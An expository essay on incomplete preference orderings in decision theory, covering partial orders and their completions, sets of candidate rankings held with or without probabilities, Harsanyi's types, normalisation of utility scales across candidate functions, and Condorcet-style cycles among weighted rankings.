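# Incomplete preference orderings and sets of candidate completions

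## Partial orders, completions and conjectures

An agent has an incomplete preference ordering when it ranks some pairs of options but not others. Decision theory and economics usually assume completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Several of the theorists who built the theory had doubts about that assumption. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) collects some of their remarks, including Robert Aumann's 1962 comment that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.

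Gaps in a preference ordering are common and often harmless. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), describe a person who must choose one of five objects and knows that she likes the first better than the other four. She does not need to rank the other four. The gaps matter when the first object is unavailable, or when she must choose between two things she has never managed to compare.

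One way to model an agent with incomplete preferences is to represent its existing comparisons as a partial order, together with a set of complete rankings that agree with them. The agent treats each of these rankings as a possible completion of its preferences, without assigning probabilities to them. A rival model does assign probabilities to the complete rankings. On another view, there is no ranking to complete.

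### Preference, indifference and gaps

A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that A and B are equally good for it. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff treat four properties as part of the meaning of these terms. If A ≻ B, then B ≻ A is false. If A ~ B, then B ~ A. Every option is as good as itself, and A ≻ B and A ~ B cannot both hold. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that A is better than B or equally good.

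Transitivity and completeness are further properties that don't follow from the meaning of the words. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Completeness requires that for any two options, at least one of A ≻ B, A ~ B and B ≻ A holds. An agent with gaps in its preferences violates completeness but may still satisfy transitivity. If it does, its existing strict preferences form a strict partial order, a relation that is transitive and has no cycles but need not cover every pair. This relation is the agent's *known order*. In an *unranked pair*, the agent prefers neither option, and the two are not equally good for it.

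The last clause of that definition needs some defence, because an unranked pair looks much like a tie. In both cases the agent prefers neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one of the options slightly. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, quotes an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang in which a person compares a career as a corporate lawyer (A) with one as a philosopher (B) and finds neither better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary gives a third option, A+, which she certainly prefers to A. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so she would have to prefer A+ to B. But many people in her position would still be undecided between A+ and B, so for them A and B were not tied.

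The argument is older than Chang's version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it for preferences in 1954, Duncan Luce published a form of it in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied it to the value of options, using the example of careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

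Raleigh objects that the argument proves less than its proponents suppose. The step from "A+ ≻ A and A ~ B" to "A+ ≻ B" relies on transitivity across a mixture of preference and indifference. Someone more committed to completeness can conclude instead that transitivity fails. The person prefers neither A nor B, so by completeness A and B are tied, yet she does not prefer A+ to B. The case shows only that the person's attitudes, transitivity and completeness cannot all hold. Transitivity can plausibly fail in actual people. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff repeat the old example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, yet clearly prefers the first to the last.

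This seems right as a point of logic. The known order holds on either reading, because it requires only that strict preferences be transitive, and the reversed argument doesn't challenge that. The small improvement doesn't settle how to interpret the leftover pairs. If they are ties that fail to be transitive, no complete and transitive ranking could describe the agent, and there is little point in collecting candidates for one. Anyone who works with completions has therefore already assumed transitivity, and needs grounds for it other than the example of the lawyer and the philosopher.

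### Four options and their completions

The smallest example that shows most of the important features has four options: A+, A, B+ and B. Option B+ is the philosopher's career with an extra $1,000. The agent knows that A+ ≻ A and B+ ≻ B, and it has no other preferences.

Four pairs remain, each with one legal and one philosophical career, and none of them can be a tie. A tie between A and B, or between A+ and B+, would put A+ above B. A tie between A and B+ would put A+ above B+, and a tie between A+ and B would put B+ above A+. The known order contains none of these preferences, so all four pairs are unranked.

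A *completion* is a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, that keeps every strict preference in the known partial order. The four options A+, A, B+ and B can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Half of these rankings put A+ above A, and half of those also put B+ above B, which leaves six completions without ties.

| Completion without ties | A+ over B+ | A+ over B | A over B+ | A over B |
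|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A+ ≻ B+ ≻ A ≻ B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A+ ≻ B+ ≻ B ≻ A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B+ ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ B | no | yes | no | yes |
| B+ ≻ A+ ≻ B ≻ A | no | yes | no | no |
| B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A | no | no | no | no |
| Number of completions in favour | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Allowing ties raises the number of completions to 13. Six completions have a single tie. A+ and B+ can tie for first, with A and B below them in either order, or A and B can tie for last, with A+ and B+ above them in either order. The other two are A+ ≻ A ~ B+ ≻ B and B+ ≻ B ~ A+ ≻ A. One more completion, A+ ~ B+ ≻ A ~ B, has two ties. The small improvement rules out only that the agent *now* finds A and B equally good, so a completion can still contain a tie. A completion fills the gaps in the agent's present preferences, and equality is one way to fill them, provided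 that the rest of the ranking is adjusted to match.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has a linear extension, which is a completion without ties. For a finite set of options, one can prove this by taking any unranked pair, placing one option above the other, adding every comparison that transitivity then forces, and repeating until no gaps remain. No step can create a cycle, because placing x above y would do so only if y were already above x, in which case the pair would already be ranked. In the example, if the agent places A above B+, transitivity puts A+ above B+, A above B and A+ above B, which completes the ranking. Placing A above B instead forces only A+ above B and leaves three of the six completions possible. For infinite sets of options, the proof also requires a form of the axiom of choice.

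In *Partially Ordered Sets*, Dushnik and Miller (1941) used Szpilrajn's result to show that a partial order is the intersection of its completions. For any unranked pair x and y, one completion puts x above y and another puts y above x. If a set contains two such completions for every unranked pair, its members all agree on exactly the comparisons in the known order. They agree on every known comparison because every completion contains it, and they disagree on every unranked pair because at least two of them rank it in opposite ways. Such a set of complete rankings can therefore replace the known order without losing information.

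The set need not be large. In the example two completions suffice:

- A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B
- B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A

The two rankings agree that A+ ≻ A and that B+ ≻ B, and they disagree about every pair that mixes the two careers. Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of tie-free rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons in that order. The dimension is two here, but they show that for every number there is a partial order with that dimension. For example, the six nonempty proper subsets of a three-element set, ordered by inclusion, have dimension three.

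These theorems concern only strict preferences. An agent may also know that some options are equally good, and Bossert's *Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (1999) shows how to extend the results to this case. The method treats each group of equally good options as a single item, completes the order among the groups, and then replaces each group with its tied members. Bengt Hansson had proved the corresponding version of Szpilrajn's theorem in 1968, and David Donaldson and John Weymark the corresponding version of the intersection result in 1998.

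### The known order together with a conjecture set

The first of the three models is a pair (≻, C), where ≻ is the known order and C is a non-empty set of completions of ≻ that the agent treats as candidates. We call C the *conjecture set* and each of its members a conjecture. The agent attaches no probabilities to the conjectures.

Kaivanto comes closest to this among earlier authors. He considers three options, A+, A and B, where the only known preference is A+ ≻ A. He lists the three strict rankings that agree with it, recovers the partial order as their intersection, and doubts that anyone could determine a prior probability over these rankings. His set always contains every completion, whereas a conjecture set may leave some out.

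Although the known order is just the intersection of its completions, the set of completions adds information in two ways. First, different sets can have the same intersection. Only one tie-free completion puts A above B+, and only one puts B above A+, so a tie-free set yields the known order exactly when it contains both of these. Each of the other four completions can be included or left out, which makes 16 such sets. An agent with the smallest set, whose only conjectures are A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B and B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A, has not decided between law and philosophy, but on either conjecture the $1,000 makes no difference to which career wins. An agent with the largest set, which contains all six completions, has the same known order but leaves open that the $1,000 might change which career wins, as it does in A+ ≻ B+ ≻ A ≻ B. No partial order over the four options can record that difference, because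 it concerns which answers to several comparisons can occur together.

Secondly, all the conjectures in a set may share a comparison that the agent does not yet know. Suppose that the conjectures are A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B and A+ ≻ B+ ≻ A ≻ B. Both rank A+ above B+ and B, and A above B, and they differ only on how A compares with B+. The known order still contains only A+ ≻ A and B+ ≻ B. The agent could later add the conjecture B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A without retracting anything it knows, and A+ ≻ B+ would then no longer hold in every conjecture. It could never add a ranking with A above A+, because that would contradict the known order. The model therefore records the known order separately instead of deriving it from the set.

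Such extra agreement usually comes from assumptions about what a sensible ranking looks like. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives an example with options scored on three criteria. An adviser knows only that the client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that changing a score two options share does not change how they compare. Every candidate model that meets this condition ranks (3, 0, 2) above (3, 4, 0), although the client never compared them. The client "necessarily" prefers the first, meaning that all the candidates agree. The candidates still disagree about how to rank (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2).

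A similar assumption reduces the number of completions in the four-option example from six to four. If adding $1,000 to both careers cannot change which is better, then A+ beats B+ exactly when A beats B. This rules out A+ ≻ B+ ≻ B ≻ A and B+ ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ B. The intersection of the remaining four completions is still the known order, so here the assumption links comparisons to one another without settling any of them. How far a conjecture set goes beyond the known order therefore depends on what the agent assumed when it drew up the set, and those assumptions may be wrong.

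### What a distribution would add

The rival model assigns probabilities, called *weights*, to the completions. If each of the six tie-free completions has a weight of 1/6, the bottom row of the table can be read as probabilities. A+ is better than B with probability 5/6, A is better than B with probability 1/2, and A is better than B+ with probability 1/6. With the conjecture set alone, the agent can say only that each of these comparisons is possible and that its reverse is too.

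The two models differ mainly over whether an agent has good reason to adopt particular weights on the completions. Counting completions requires only a set. Kaivanto counts them in his three-option case, where A+ comes first in two of the three rankings and B in one, and then lets the rankings vote. But "five completions out of six" becomes a probability of 5/6 only if we assume the six are equally likely, and the known order does not include that assumption. Equal weights on all 13 completions, ties included, would give 11/13, 5/13 and 1/13 for the same three comparisons. A distribution yields a set if the agent keeps every completion with a positive weight and drops the weights, but the set alone does not determine the weights.

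So far, neither model contains any information about *how much* better one option is than another. The completion A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B is the same whether the careers differ hugely and the salaries hardly at all, or the other way round, and it can be represented by the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 or by 100, 99, 1, 0. The choice of numbers matters when the agent chooses between gambles, because it has to average the numbers. Each completion then needs a *utility function*, which assigns numbers that give both the order of the options and the sizes of the differences between them. Many utility functions fit the same completion, and an agent that is unsure of its ranking will often be at least as unsure of the sizes.

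### The word "conjecture"

Economists call a member of such a set a "completion"; "conjecture" is not a standard name for it. For example, *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) assigns a "canonical completion" to a preorder (a transitive relation that may have gaps and ties). Kaivanto uses "coherent completions", a term from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In work on choice with several criteria, "compatible models" or "compatible utility functions" play the same role.

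In game theory, "conjecture" has a different meaning: a belief about what other people will do. Authors disagree about whether such a belief includes probabilities. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) defines a player's conjecture as a probability distribution over the other players' actions. *Consistent Conjectures in Dynamic Matching Markets* (Doval and Schenone, 2024) studies people who may wait for a better partner, and defines a person's conjecture as a non-empty set of the matchings that might follow, without probabilities. A conjecture in the sense used here also has no probabilities, but it is a single ranking of the agent's own options, taken from a set of such rankings, whereas Doval and Schenone use the word for the whole set of matchings.

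### Three kinds of incompleteness

The model that fits an agent depends partly on why its preferences have gaps. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff classify these gaps by whether they can be resolved and, if so, in how many ways.

Some gaps can be resolved in exactly one way, because the agent has a complete ranking that she could discover by introspection, observation or inference but has not yet discovered. Probabilities over completions fit this case naturally, since one completion is right and the agent doesn't know which. Raleigh reports that the philosopher Donald Regan takes this view of hard cases in general. According to Regan, a fully rational person who could not choose between the two careers should conclude only that she is uncertain how they compare.

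Other gaps can be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines how the agent will resolve them. For example, someone who could take up either law or philosophy may come to rank first whichever one they take up. A set of conjectures without probabilities suits this case well, because no single completion is the true one. One can still assign probabilities to how the agent will eventually resolve the gap, however, and one can also use a set without probabilities for a hidden ranking, leaving one's ignorance of it unquantified.

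A third group of gaps cannot be resolved. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff mention a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, because she has no common basis for comparing the two losses. The natural view is that any completion would add a preference she does not have and has no reason to acquire. Some philosophers also say that such options are incommensurable, or that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

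Cailloux and Destercke distinguish more coarsely between gaps that reflect missing knowledge of the agent's preferences and gaps where the agent is known to have no preference. They point out that the same report supports different inferences in the two cases. Suppose *a* is reported to be maximal among *a*, *b* and *c*, meaning that the agent prefers neither *b* nor *c* to *a*. If the agent has a complete ranking that the observer has not fully seen, then, ties aside, it must prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*. If the gaps are in the agent's preferences themselves, that conclusion does not follow, because the agent may have no preference between *a* and the others.

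## The view that candidate completions should carry probabilities

The standard method in decision theory for handling ignorance of a fact is to give each possibility a probability and choose the option that does best on average. The Bayesian view of incomplete preferences treats an undiscovered ranking as an unknown fact and applies this method to the candidate completions.

### The case for weights

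When people say they don't know their preferences, much of what they don't know is facts about the world. Someone torn between law and philosophy may not know how dull she would find contract work, or whether students would listen to her. Few people would object if she assigned probabilities to either. She may also not know how much dullness she would put up with for a better salary. This seems to be the same kind of uncertainty, because she also learns about it by trying things and noticing how she reacts. Anyone who accepts probabilities for the dullness of the work but not for her tolerance of dullness has to explain how the two differ.

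Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, treats uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about utilities in the same way. In his model, a player's payoff function combines the physical outcome of each choice with the utility the player gets from that outcome. A player may be ignorant of either, even when the utility function is his own. Under what Harsanyi calls the Bayesian hypothesis, the player assigns a joint probability distribution to everything he does not know and maximises his expected payoff.

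Harsanyi defines a player's subjective probabilities by the player's own choices, and the same method seems to work for weights on completions. We can ask the undecided person to choose between two bets, and she has to pick one even if she says she has no such weights. One bet pays $100 if she turns out to rank law above philosophy, and the other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she takes the first bet when 60 of the balls are red and the second when 80 are, her weight on law lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and further offers will narrow this range.

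The best argument for weights, though, is that they can reflect evidence. Suppose that she has enjoyed every legal job she has had and few of her seminars, and is 95% sure that she ranks law first. Her conjecture set contains a law-first completion and a philosophy-first completion, just as it would if she were 95% sure that she ranks philosophy first. A choice rule that uses only the set must therefore recommend the same thing in both cases, although her evidence supports opposite rankings. She could drop the 5% completion from the set, but that would be a crude use of weights, since it rounds one of them down to zero.

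### From weights to a choice

The procedure needs a utility function u for each completion and a weight w for each, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of an option x is then

V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. In the four-option example, suppose that the agent puts 0.6 on A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B and 0.4 on B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A, and that on both completions the choice of career matters ten times as much as the extra $1,000.

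| Option | Utility if law-first (weight 0.6) | Utility if philosophy-first (weight 0.4) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B+ | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The agent takes law with the higher salary. The sums also give it a complete ranking. This ranking preserves the known preferences for A+ over A and B+ over B, because they hold on every candidate and therefore on average.

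This lets the Bayesian explain why a $1,000 raise can leave a person undecided. With weights of 0.5 each, A and B both score 5, so the raise decides the choice. With the weights in the table, A scores 6 and B scores 4, and A stays ahead whichever option gets the raise. On this view, if the raise leaves a person undecided, her scores must already differ by more than the raise is worth, and she hesitates because they are hard to work out.

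Computer scientists use the same sum when a program makes decisions for a user whose utility function is only partly known. Boutilier (2003) calls the quantity "expected expected utility", because the value of a gamble is averaged over its outcomes and then over the candidate utility functions. In moral philosophy, the candidates are moral theories, the weights are a person's credences in them, and utility is replaced by "choice-worthiness", the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes maximising expected choice-worthiness as the most widely suggested way to take uncertainty about moral theories into account.

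### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi was mainly concerned with other people's preferences. When two players don't know each other's payoff functions, what the first should do depends on what she believes the second wants, on what she believes he believes she wants, and so on without end.

He gets around this by treating each player as a random draw from a population of *types*. Econlib describes a type as a set of possible preferences together with the player's probabilities for the other players' types. Everyone knows the joint distribution of types, but each player knows only his or her own type. This one distribution replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and a game whose rules the players don't know becomes one with known rules and a hidden chance move at the start.

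Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between a concert and a film without consulting each other. Ann wants company, so her payoff is 3 if they meet at the concert, 2 if they meet at the film and 0 if they miss each other. Ben cares only about the entertainment. He is one of two types, and he knows which. The concert type gets 1 from the concert and 0 from the film, and the film type gets the reverse. Ann assigns probability p to Ben being the concert type.

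Each type of Ben goes to the event he prefers, so Ann expects 3p from the concert and 2(1 − p) from the film, and she should choose the concert if p is above 0.4. A probability distribution over someone's preferences works here as the Bayesian says it should, because Ann doesn't know how Ben ranks the two evenings and can use her best guess to decide where to go.

Multiplying the film type's payoffs by 1,000 changes neither his choice to go to the film nor Ann's threshold of 0.4. Ann uses Ben's preferences only to predict where he will be, and she values every outcome with her own utility function. She never adds one type's utility to the other's. The success of Harsanyi's method with other people's preferences therefore doesn't show that an agent can average over candidates for its *own* preferences.

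Harsanyi allows for a player who is ignorant of part of his own payoff function. If no player knows some parameter of it, each replaces his payoff with its expected value over that parameter. This is harmless when the parameter is physical, such as how much profit a given price will bring a firm, because a single utility function assigns values to all the possible profits. When the unknown parameter belongs to the utility function itself, averaging makes sense only if all the candidate functions use the same unit. Harsanyi's definitions put all of a player's values on one "utility line" from the start, so the question of a common unit does not arise.

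### Weights without a common scale

Suppose an agent is unsure whether it prefers x to y or y to x. The first candidate, with weight 0.7, has u₁(x) = 1 and u₁(y) = 0. The second, with weight 0.3, has u₂(x) = 0 and u₂(y) = 3. The weighted sum is 0.7 for x and 0.9 for y, so the agent should choose y. Dividing u₂ by 3 lowers u₂(y) to 1. The weighted sum is then 0.7 for x and 0.3 for y, so the agent should choose x.

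Dividing u₂ by 3 changes none of the preferences it represents, whether between sure things or between gambles. A utility function's unit and zero are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The choice of zero doesn't affect which option wins, because adding a constant to u₂ raises the scores of x and y equally, but the choice of unit can. If the gap between x and y is k times as large for the second candidate as for the first, y wins whenever 0.3k exceeds 0.7, or k is above 7/3. The two rankings and the two weights don't determine k. Giving the second candidate a smaller weight only raises the threshold. With a weight of 0.01, y still wins if k is above 99.

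The betting test for weights has the same problem, because it measures them only if the observer already knows the scale. Suppose that an agent gives the first candidate a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, and that a $100 prize is worth 1 unit to it on the first and 3 on the second. A bet that pays $100 if the first candidate is right is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, while $100 for certain is worth (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 3) = 1.6. The agent will swap this bet for one that pays $100 on drawing a red ball from the urn once more than about 44% of the balls are red. An observer who assumed that the prize was worth the same on both candidates would infer a weight of 0.44 rather than 0.7.

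Boutilier concedes that decisions by expected expected utility are sensitive to how each utility function is represented, and uses the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which the procedure is sensible. Economists face the same problem when they compare utility between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example in which it is meaningless, given Alice's and Bob's utility functions, to claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. The problem also arises in comparing moral theories. Halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population is wrong according to average utilitarianism, and failing to do so is wrong according to total utilitarianism, but it is hard to say which wrong is greater. Several philosophers have concluded that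 such comparisons are always or nearly always impossible, and have rejected the weighted sum for that reason.

### Proposals for fixing the scale

An obvious fix is to use something worth the same on every candidate as the unit, but the result can depend on which unit is chosen. The table of careers implicitly used money, making $1,000 worth one unit on both completions. Suppose that if the agent ranks law first, $10,000 would make up for having to do philosophy, and that if it ranks philosophy first, $30,000 would make up for having to do law. If these completions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and money is the unit, A scores 6 and B scores 12. If the gap between the careers is the unit, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Both units look reasonable, but using them leads to different career recommendations.

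The same thing happens with total and average utilitarianism. If they agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population size, because the stakes in a world of billions are vastly larger on that theory. If they agree instead about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism decides almost everything. In both cases, the anchor can outweigh a person's much greater confidence in the other theory.

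Statistical normalisation uses a chosen measure of spread instead of an anchor. It rescales every candidate utility function so that all of them spread the options equally widely by that measure.

| Method | Quantity that the method sets equal for all candidates |
|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst |
| Max-mean | Best option minus the average |
| Mean-min | Average minus the worst option |
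| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean |
| MADAM | Average distance from the median option |
| MD | Average distance between two options |

Range normalisation is the oldest and simplest method. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, and work on measuring utility often adopts it as a convention. For instance, *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) assumes that a decision maker has a true utility function that the modeller only partly knows, and gives every candidate the value 0 at the lowest outcome and 1 at the highest. This is a free choice of unit for a single utility function, but averaging several functions normalised this way assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally on all of them.

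*Statistical normalization methods* judges the six by a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on what the person does. Max-mean and mean-min violate this principle. Suppose there are ten options. One candidate values the first nine at 1 and the last at 0, and a second candidate values the first nine at 0 and the last at 1. By symmetry, the gap between 0 and 1 should count equally on both candidates. But the best option is 0.1 above the average on the first candidate and 0.9 above it on the second, so max-mean stretches the first candidate to nine times the size of the second. Mean-min does the reverse.

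Range normalisation treats these two alike but gives the wrong answer in other cases. In one of the paper's examples, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the gap between lying and not lying on the absolutist theory as large as the gap between the utilitarian extremes. It therefore implies that Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

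Equalizing variances reduces this distortion. In a smaller example, one candidate puts five of ten options at 1 and five at 0, while the other puts one at 1, one at 0, four at 0.6 and four at 0.4. Suppose the first candidate puts two options at 1 and 0, and the second puts them at 0.4 and 0.6. With equal ranges, the second candidate's ranking of the two prevails only if its weight is above 83%. Equal variances lower that threshold to 71%, because the second candidate's values are more bunched together and so are stretched by a factor of about 2.1. The paper also gives two ways of making "equal say" precise. Variance, range and MADAM can each be derived from reasonable axioms under one of them, and variance and MD under the other. The paper tentatively prefers variance because only variance can be derived under both. *Moral Uncertainty*, a later book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), has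 a chapter on "variance voting", which applies the method to theories that measure differences but share no unit.

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli had objected that other statistics would serve as well as the range for normalisation, and the axioms are a fair answer to that objection. They do not answer a more basic one, that some candidates really do have higher stakes. Fairness doesn't require equal variances, because a theory or a completion, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. If law and philosophy would suit the agent almost equally well on one candidate, while on the other the wrong career would make its life miserable, equal variances erase that difference. The one attraction of erasing it is that this stops a candidate with a tiny weight and enormous stakes from determining every choice. Suppose that someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001%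 to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories assign the same value to a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions. But an agent that rescales to avoid this result has adopted a policy about how much influence candidates should have, without finding out how much is at stake on each.

Any measure of spread also depends on which options it covers. "Narrow" versions rescale the candidates for each decision, using only the options on offer. "Broad" versions use one scale for all decisions, based on an average over every set of options the agent might face, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each set. The paper favors the broad version but acknowledges that people will often have little idea how to apply it, since they would have to know where an option lies among all possible options. It replies that the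 aim is to give a criterion of what is right, not a procedure for deciding. This reply gives up much of the method's appeal, which was that it tells an undecided agent what to do.

### Majorities that run in a circle

One could avoid the scale altogether and prefer whichever option is more *probably* preferred. This rule needs only the weights and the rankings. Put a weight of 1/3 on each of three completions:

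- x ≻ y ≻ z
- y ≻ z ≻ x
- z ≻ x ≻ y

The first and third completions put x above y, so x is better than y with probability 2/3. The first and second put y above z, and the second and third put z above x, so y is better than z and z is better than x, each with probability 2/3. The agent should therefore prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even though each completion is transitive. The same cycle arises with unequal weights, as long as these three completions share all the weight and each has less than half.

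This is Condorcet's paradox from the theory of voting, with completions in place of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that such a cycle gives no guidance to someone choosing among all three options, since each is worse than one of the others. An agent can therefore have an exact probability distribution over complete rankings without having a single ranking that summarizes it.

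The circle also explains why narrow rescaling fails. When two options are available and count equally, all six methods in the table make the difference between them the same size on every candidate, so the agent chooses whichever option is ranked higher by candidates with more total weight. An agent offered one pair at a time therefore chooses x over y, y over z and z over x.

The standard Bayesian reply is that options should be ranked by weighted sums of utility on a fixed scale, not by pairwise probabilities. Because these sums are numbers, the ranking can't be cyclic. If each of the three completions assigns 2, 1 and 0 to its options, all three options tie at 1. But if the first completion gives its top option, x, a value of 3 instead of 2, x wins with 4/3. The reply therefore works only if the agent has a common scale for the completions, which the rule of probable preference was meant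 to avoid.

Two other repairs use rankings alone. The agent could follow its single most probable completion, which gives a consistent ranking but ignores all the others. With weights of 0.4 on x ≻ y ≻ z, 0.3 on y ≻ z ≻ x and 0.3 on z ≻ y ≻ x, it would choose x, the worst option with probability 0.6. It could instead use the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for moral theories that only rank their options. Each option gets one point for every option below it, and the agent averages the points by weight. This produces no cycles within a fixed menu, but how it ranks two options can depend on a third. With weights of 0.6 on x ≻ y ≻ z and 0.4 on y ≻ z ≻ x, x gets 1.2 points and y gets 1.4 when all three are on offer, so y wins. If z is removed, x beats y by 0.6 to 0.4, even though z is worse than y on both completions. The rule in effect treats every step down a ranking as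 an equal loss, and the number of steps between two options can change with the menu.

### Acting on a best guess

Critics often call the weights arbitrary, since nothing in the known order favours 0.7 over 0.6, and even equal weights depend on how one counts the completions. Defenders of acting on one's best guess reply that the same objection would rule out many reasonable judgements. People cross a familiar bridge even though nobody can derive from first principles the probability that it will hold. Political forecasters assign exact probabilities to events without close precedents, with no formal theory to justify the numbers, and some forecasts prove more accurate than others. Mathematicians often see that a conjecture is true before anyone can prove it. A person may therefore have good reasons for a judgement before she can state them. She also need not write down a number, as long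 as she acts as if enough thought would lead her to one.

The same defenders say that someone who finds considerations on both sides and cannot weigh them should treat them as balanced in expectation and let any further evidence settle the decision. Their opponents find this implausible when the further evidence is trivial compared with the considerations she already has, which is the same intuition as in the $1,000 raise example.

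This seems largely right as a defence of weights on a hidden ranking. Such weights can be better or worse, and a person who keeps predicting what she will like can check her predictions against what she turns out to like. But the defence doesn't extend to the scale used to compare u₁ and u₂. Forecasters earn trust because we can eventually check their forecasts against events, and no event will show that a unit of u₂ was worth three units of u₁.

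Making a best guess about the scale in the same way does not help either. Suppose the two candidates have weights of 0.5 each, with u₁(x) = 1 and u₁(y) = 0 on the first, and u₂(x) = 0 and u₂(y) = k on the second. The agent thinks k is equally likely to be 3 or 1/3. The average of k is 5/3, so y beats x by 0.83 to 0.5. But the agent could instead take the second candidate's difference as the unit. The first candidate's difference is then 1/k, which also averages 5/3, so x beats y by 0.83 to 0.5. The agent has the same beliefs in both calculations, but the result depends on which candidate supplies the unit.

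All of this assumes that there is a hidden ranking to guess. The other sort of undecided person will instead come to prefer whichever career she takes up. Her weight on the law-first completion might be 0.9 if she goes into law and 0.1 if she goes into philosophy. *Statistical normalization methods* rules out such cases by assuming that a person's credences in theories are independent of her credences about which option she will choose. Without that assumption, whichever career she expects to choose looks much better. She could instead score each career with the weights she would have after choosing it. If the preferred career is worth 10 and the other 0, and if her two possible later selves share a scale, each career scores 9, so an extra $1,000 on either salary should decide her choice.

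## The view that candidate completions should be held without probabilities

An agent can refuse to assign probabilities to its candidate rankings and still assign them to other things. It may give a probability to rain, or to contract work being dull, but hold that nothing it knows supports a probability for "I rank law above philosophy". It then has only the conjecture set, and needs ways of choosing that don't require probabilities over the rankings.

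### Reasons to refuse weights

Often there is no evidence for assigning particular probabilities to the candidate completions. Someone who has enjoyed nine of her ten legal jobs can base a probability on that record, but for someone comparing two careers she has never tried, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 fit what she knows equally well. Liu (2020), in *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*, describes a similar problem with events. An agent that lacks robust statistical information may have no basis for judging either of two events more probable, and may reasonably suspend its preference between acts that depend on them. Savage considered allowing such gaps in his theory of subjective probability but suspected that the idea was "a blind alley". Liu revises the first five of Savage's axioms so that they don't require completeness, and still derives an orderly relation of "more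 probable than" that leaves some pairs of events unranked.

If an agent gives every completion equal weight, the resulting probabilities depend on which completions the agent counts, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. In the four-option example, with the same known order, the probability that A beats B+ is 1/6 if the agent excludes ties and 1/13 if the agent includes them. If the agent excludes ties and also assumes that equal raises cannot change which career is better, only four completions remain and the probability is 1/4.

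Weights also commit the agent to treating its list of candidates as complete. Ten options with no known preferences among them have 3,628,800 completions without ties, and each fits infinitely many utility functions, so in practice an agent considers only a handful. If their weights add up to 1, the agent treats every ranking it has not thought of as impossible. It could reserve a weight of 0.1 for "something else", but then it could not compute the weighted sum, which needs a utility for each option on every candidate. A missing candidate can also mislead an agent that uses no weights, because the listed candidates may agree on a comparison that the missing one would reverse. But that agent has not assumed that its list is complete, and because it records its known order separately, it can tell which comparisons depend on the list.

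Many Bayesians reply that an agent must have coherent probabilities or lose money for certain. Suppose someone pays $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she ranks law first, and another $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she does not. She pays $1.80 and gets back $1. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *The Credence Assumption*, a blog post on such arguments, objects that they apply only to someone who gives every belief a number, which no law of nature requires. The post is wrong to rest all these arguments on Cox's theorem, a result about numerical measures of belief that the betting argument doesn't use, but its main point survives. If every belief has a number, any two beliefs are comparable in strength, so the argument assumes for beliefs the completeness that is in dispute for preferences. An agent that buys the law ticket below $0.30, sells it above $0.70 and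 otherwise declines to trade has no single probability for law, and nobody can use these tickets to guarantee it a loss.

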